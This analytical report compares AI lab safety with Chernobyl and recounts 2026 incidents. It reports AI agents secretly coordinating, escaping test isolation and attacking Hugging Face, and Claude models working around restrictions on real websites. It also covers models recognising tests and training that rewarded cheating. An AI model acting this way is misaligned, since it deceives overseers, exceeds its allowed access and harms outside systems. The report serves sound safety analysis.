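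The claim about written limits was too strong even then. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar documents. These policies describe dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards a lab should have before it goes further. Chernobyl's limit of 15 rods was more exact, but nobody had explained to the operators why it mattered for safety, so it gave them little protection.

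Yudkowsky's point is stronger if it concerns binding limits. The Chernobyl crew broke a rule set by others, whereas a lab writes its own rules and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The reasoning Coxon described makes such promises hard to keep. At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Dwyer did not say how anyone would measure that, and declined to put a number on the risk of catastrophe.

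Chernobyl sets a poor standard for continuous monitoring, because the operators were at their desks all night but their instruments did not warn them of the surge in time. Labs monitor training runs largely to check that the hardware is working and the model is learning. Monitoring for dangerous behaviour is harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that the company took days to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. That happened during an internal test, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully.

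Yudkowsky's best point is that AI lacks a theory of how its systems work, although Chernobyl did not fully meet that standard either. The RBMK's design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, when in operation it was positive, so the staff were relying on a theory that was wrong about the most important danger. But physicists could find the error, and some did years before the accident. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to consult. Kokotajlo compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part. The insiders' estimates of disaster also vary widely. Hubinger's figure was above 10% within a decade, Turner gives roughly one in three for an AI takeover, and Coxon thinks loss of control is more likely than not. These are personal judgements about somewhat different outcomes, and nobody can derive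 them from a model of how the systems work.

The possibility of deception has no counterpart at Chernobyl. The plant's instruments were slow and incomplete, but the reactor did not behave differently when someone was reading them. Coxon told Mills that AI models know when someone is testing them and think about it, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. In 2026, system cards, the reports that labs publish about new models, also described models recognising tests. A model may recognise a test without cheating on it, but good results become less reassuring. Kokotajlo said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests before they coordinated in secret.

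### A reactor whose builders understood it

Yudkowsky developed the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively, would kill everyone if any group built it with methods and understanding like today's. They want an international treaty to monitor most advanced AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

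Chernobyl appears in chapter 10, *A Cursed Problem*, which explains why they think such a system would be so hard to make safe. They compare the task to building nuclear reactors, launching space probes and securing computers. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) sets out the reasoning. A self-amplifying nuclear reaction can outrun any human response, and the margin for error may be narrow. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch. Computer defences must withstand an intelligent adversary, which in this case could be the AI itself.

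Chernobyl illustrates the problem of speed well, but it cannot show that AI has a similar threshold, or where it would be.

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast such ignorance with the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, in the middle of a large city. High-school dropouts stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and more than 45 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. The pile had no containment building, and one of its control rods was a sheet of cadmium nailed to a wooden plank.

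Fermi nevertheless knew how the pile would behave. Its behavior depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Delayed neutrons, about 0.65% of the total, keep that growth slow enough to control until the factor reaches about 1.0065.

On 2 December Fermi ordered the control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down. He had raised the neutron multiplication factor to only 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from a steady reaction to an uncontrollable one.

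Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks could not have replaced it. This challenges reformers who want labs to copy nuclear safety practice. If nobody knows what makes an AI system dangerous, auditors do not know what to look for and managers do not know where to set limits. Yudkowsky and Soares add that disagreement among experts about where the danger begins is a reason to stop, because it shows that the experts do not yet know what they are doing.

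They admit that Fermi could have been wrong. In the Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb released three times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would be inert. Fermi also ran his pile at very low power, which avoided many of the complications of a commercial reactor. Xenon and steam, which did much to destabilise the Chernobyl reactor, hardly mattered at that level. His team had also experimented with smaller piles first, so he did not rely on theory alone. The story therefore also gives some support to the view that AI developers can learn by careful steps.

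### The critics' reply

That is the main argument of Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in continued AI development, in its essay against the book. S.K. reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments. Mechanize objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables where they need evidence, and that their theory fits any behaviour an AI might show. If a chatbot is friendly, they can answer that its developers trained it to appear so. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits plans to poison the office.

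Mechanize's more important objection is to the claim that humanity gets only one try. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, seeing what went wrong and correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence because any method of control has to work the first time developers cross the gap between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that could. Mechanize sees no reason to expect a sharp break. It points out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet cannot take over the world. AI systems may spend a long time at such intermediate levels, where people can observe failures and fix them.

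Kraus shares this doubt and is also wary of the analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some historical comparisons make the problem look easier, but respond that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, cannot copy or improve themselves and are not smarter than people. Kraus replies that this is another analogy, and that someone could just as easily say nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while today's AI descends from fairly harmless chat assistants.

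The two authors respond to the point about gradual progress by arguing that an AI developers can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare trusting the earlier results to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus thinks they never make clear why the change should be so abrupt. If it were gradual, each generation of AI might help make the next one safe.

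The events of 2026 give both sides some support. Mechanize had written that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. No such plot has surfaced since, but that summer both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The companies then paused some tests to add monitoring and safeguards, which is the kind of correction Mechanize expects. Kraus reads parts of the book as suggesting that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, and the public alarm after Coxon's resignation also counts against that idea. But Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that humanity would respond badly to shocks, and a voluntary accord is only weak evidence against that prediction.

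Learning step by step also requires time between steps, which a race shortens, and tests that predict how a system will behave once it is more powerful. S.K. argues that a model which knows it cannot escape or seize power has little reason to try, so researchers can learn little from its good behaviour about what a stronger model would do. Gradual progress would not solve this problem unless researchers could tell a safe model from one that has had no opportunity to do harm.

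## How the labs' record compares, and where the comparison fails

INSAG-7, the IAEA's 1992 report, ends with a list of nine broader problems that contributed to the Chernobyl accident. Most of them concern organisations rather than reactors, so the list can serve as a checklist for AI labs. The best evidence for applying it comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers both published detailed accounts on 26 August.

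### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI meant each agent to work separately from the others and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

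OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

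The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had gone to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

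OpenAI has not named anyone who had the authority to stop the tests or who approved the restart on 7 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its technical report, promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the old rules were unclear. INSAG drew a similar lesson from the altered test at Chernobyl, that when a test cannot go as planned, staff should stop it and follow a process prepared in advance to evaluate any change. OpenAI's two documents differ on how far staff were at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have".

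OpenAI ran the tests without several safeguards. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also left out the instructions and the automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial products. It did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, although it already did this for many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring with this incident in view. Still, the missing monitoring probably mattered, whereas the blocked emergency cooling at Chernobyl made no difference to the explosion.

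OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the tests continued because staff saw no need to stop them. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. This is OpenAI's own account of its reforms, which Wijk and colleagues did not assess.

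### The sceptics' reading

Some commentators think talk of rogue AI has obscured a simpler failure. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and that journalists accepted a story that made its products look powerful. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* advised readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. The agents also reached accounts on other services, and a Georgetown University researcher said in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that in several of those cases "the front door was left open". Casper, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the test particularly well.

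Higgins goes too far in writing that the agents coordinated as instructed. OpenAI does train models to cooperate on some tasks, but not on these, and Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this was misalignment, regardless of any faults in the test environment. The claim that the incident was a marketing stunt is weaker still. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for days.

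The sceptics' main point nevertheless strengthens the comparison with Chernobyl. Blaming rogue agents can distract from the people who set up the test and let it continue, much as blaming the operators in 1986 protected the RBMK's designers. If the agents escaped because OpenAI confined them badly, the organisational failure is greater.

### Outside review and regulation

INSAG called independent technical review a cornerstone of safety. OpenAI allowed some review, and Platformer points out that no US law required it to publish so much detail. But OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to six days on its premises, chose the dates they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. The seven questions they agreed with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response to the incident.

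The investigators could not question the main model involved. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

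A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* said the report was not independent in any sense, and wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. INSAG's first report had a similar weakness because it relied on the Soviet account. OpenAI's terms excluded the kind of questions about safeguards that later led INSAG to correct that report.

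Anthropic has given outsiders a different kind of access. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

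Anthropic has also been slow to detect failures. On 9 October it disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

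The European Union has moved towards the strong, independent regulator that INSAG recommended. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing that went wrong in July. If they are right, the Commission has no power over that testing.

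### The nine problems as a checklist

The table compares INSAG's nine problems with this evidence. The pairings and ratings, and the parallels above between OpenAI's decisions and those at Chernobyl, are this report's own, not INSAG's or the labs'. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic and may not apply to other labs.

| Problem in INSAG-7 | Evidence on AI labs in 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
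| The plant fell well short of the safety standards in force when it was designed | Labs have no agreed design standards for a model to breach | Mismatch |
| Inadequate safety analysis | METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Match |
| Too little attention to independent review | Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI, but within limits it set | Partial match |
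| Operating procedures without a sound basis in safety analysis | OpenAI had tested its isolation measures, but its models defeated them | Partial match |
| Poor exchange of safety information | What one OpenAI team saw in May did not guide the response in July, though labs share some information through the Frontier Model Forum | Partial match |
| Operators' poor understanding of their plant's safety | OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages | Match |
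| Operators' lack of respect for formal procedures | OpenAI described unclear responsibilities, but no deliberate breach of its rules | Unknown |
| A regulator too weak to counter pressure for production | The EU has new powers, while the United States relies largely on voluntary promises | Partial match |
| A general lack of safety culture, nationally and locally | Incidents at two labs reveal little about habits across the industry | Unknown |

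### Differences that matter

The largest difference, reflected in the first row's mismatch, is that AI has no agreed safety analysis like the one for nuclear reactors. The Shteynberg commission could compare the RBMK with written design rules and use settled physics to calculate what its faults would do. INSAG was therefore confident that the design's deficiencies "would surely have come to light" in a competent independent review. METR's reviewers were competent and had private evidence, but they could offer only a best guess about Anthropic's models, and adding reviewers would not by itself remove that uncertainty.

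However, much of what went wrong at OpenAI had little to do with missing theory. A company can pass on a warning, monitor a test and name someone with the authority to stop it without knowing why its models cheat. Nuclear practice is therefore a better guide to how labs should run dangerous tests than to whether a model is safe.

The attack also did far less harm than Chernobyl. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and in nuclear terms it was closer to a precursor, like the Leningrad accident of 1975. INSAG considered a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 another early warning, and found that these two accidents had led to very limited changes at most. OpenAI made larger changes within weeks. But its first repair, in early July, had addressed only one weakness and not the agents' wider behaviour. INSAG warned against such narrow repairs, writing that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel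 could have started much the same accident as the faulty rods.

The labs face competition, which the Soviet nuclear industry did not, and it can both weaken and strengthen safety. OpenAI said its safety work had significantly delayed its research, and a company under more financial pressure might not accept such a delay. But separate companies can also expose one another's failures. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

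Labs are also more open than the Soviet authorities were about the rod fault. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after finding the connection and published a 37-page report five weeks later. But a lab can't disclose what it has failed to detect, and it may not disclose everything it knows. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own account was more technical than OpenAI's.

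Chernobyl's lessons may not even apply throughout the nuclear industry, because the RBMK was an unusual design. Most Western power reactors lack its positive void coefficient, so their operators can learn little from the details of the RBMK's faults. INSAG's findings on safety culture apply more widely, but one accident is not enough evidence to establish how often a weak culture leads to disaster. INSAG assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet nuclear plants, and most of those plants never had such an accident, so poor safety culture cannot by itself explain why Unit 4 exploded.

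Hatz, who reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, argues that comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ. They can provide concepts for analysing a problem, warn of approaches that failed and widen the range of policies people will consider. Chernobyl is most useful as a warning. It can alert a lab to the danger of running a test with safeguards off and warnings unexplained, but only evidence from the labs can show whether a particular remedy works there.

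### Design or culture

INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis from the operators' conduct to the reactor's design. INSAG had already recommended in 1986 that plants be made as invulnerable as possible to operator error and deliberate rule-breaking. Many of the Soviet repairs followed that principle. Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to the core, used more highly enriched fuel and made the emergency shutdown faster. They also displayed the rod margin in the control room and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

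This supports people who want developers to make models safe during training rather than guard them afterwards. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (November 2025) argues that models are easily misaligned because developers now build their abilities first and align them with human values later. It proposes redesigning the training data so that a model acquires values from the start. OpenAI's investigation gives this view some support. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that such behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

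OpenAI's experiments also support guarding models after training. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it already uses around its commercial models, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These safeguards might work less well against a model that was trying to defeat them.

The choice depends on whether a lab can verify that a change in training worked. Soviet engineers could calculate and measure how extra absorbers changed the void coefficient. Labs have no equivalent measurement, and some models recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour after retraining is weak evidence that the fault is gone. INSAG-7 supports safer design as a goal, but it gives no reason to remove the guards before anyone can check the design.

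INSAG treated design and culture as connected explanations, since the RBMK's designers had left a known fault in place. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the tests, so an institutional boundary like the one between the RBMK's designers and operators can't explain why the warning from May had so little influence in July.
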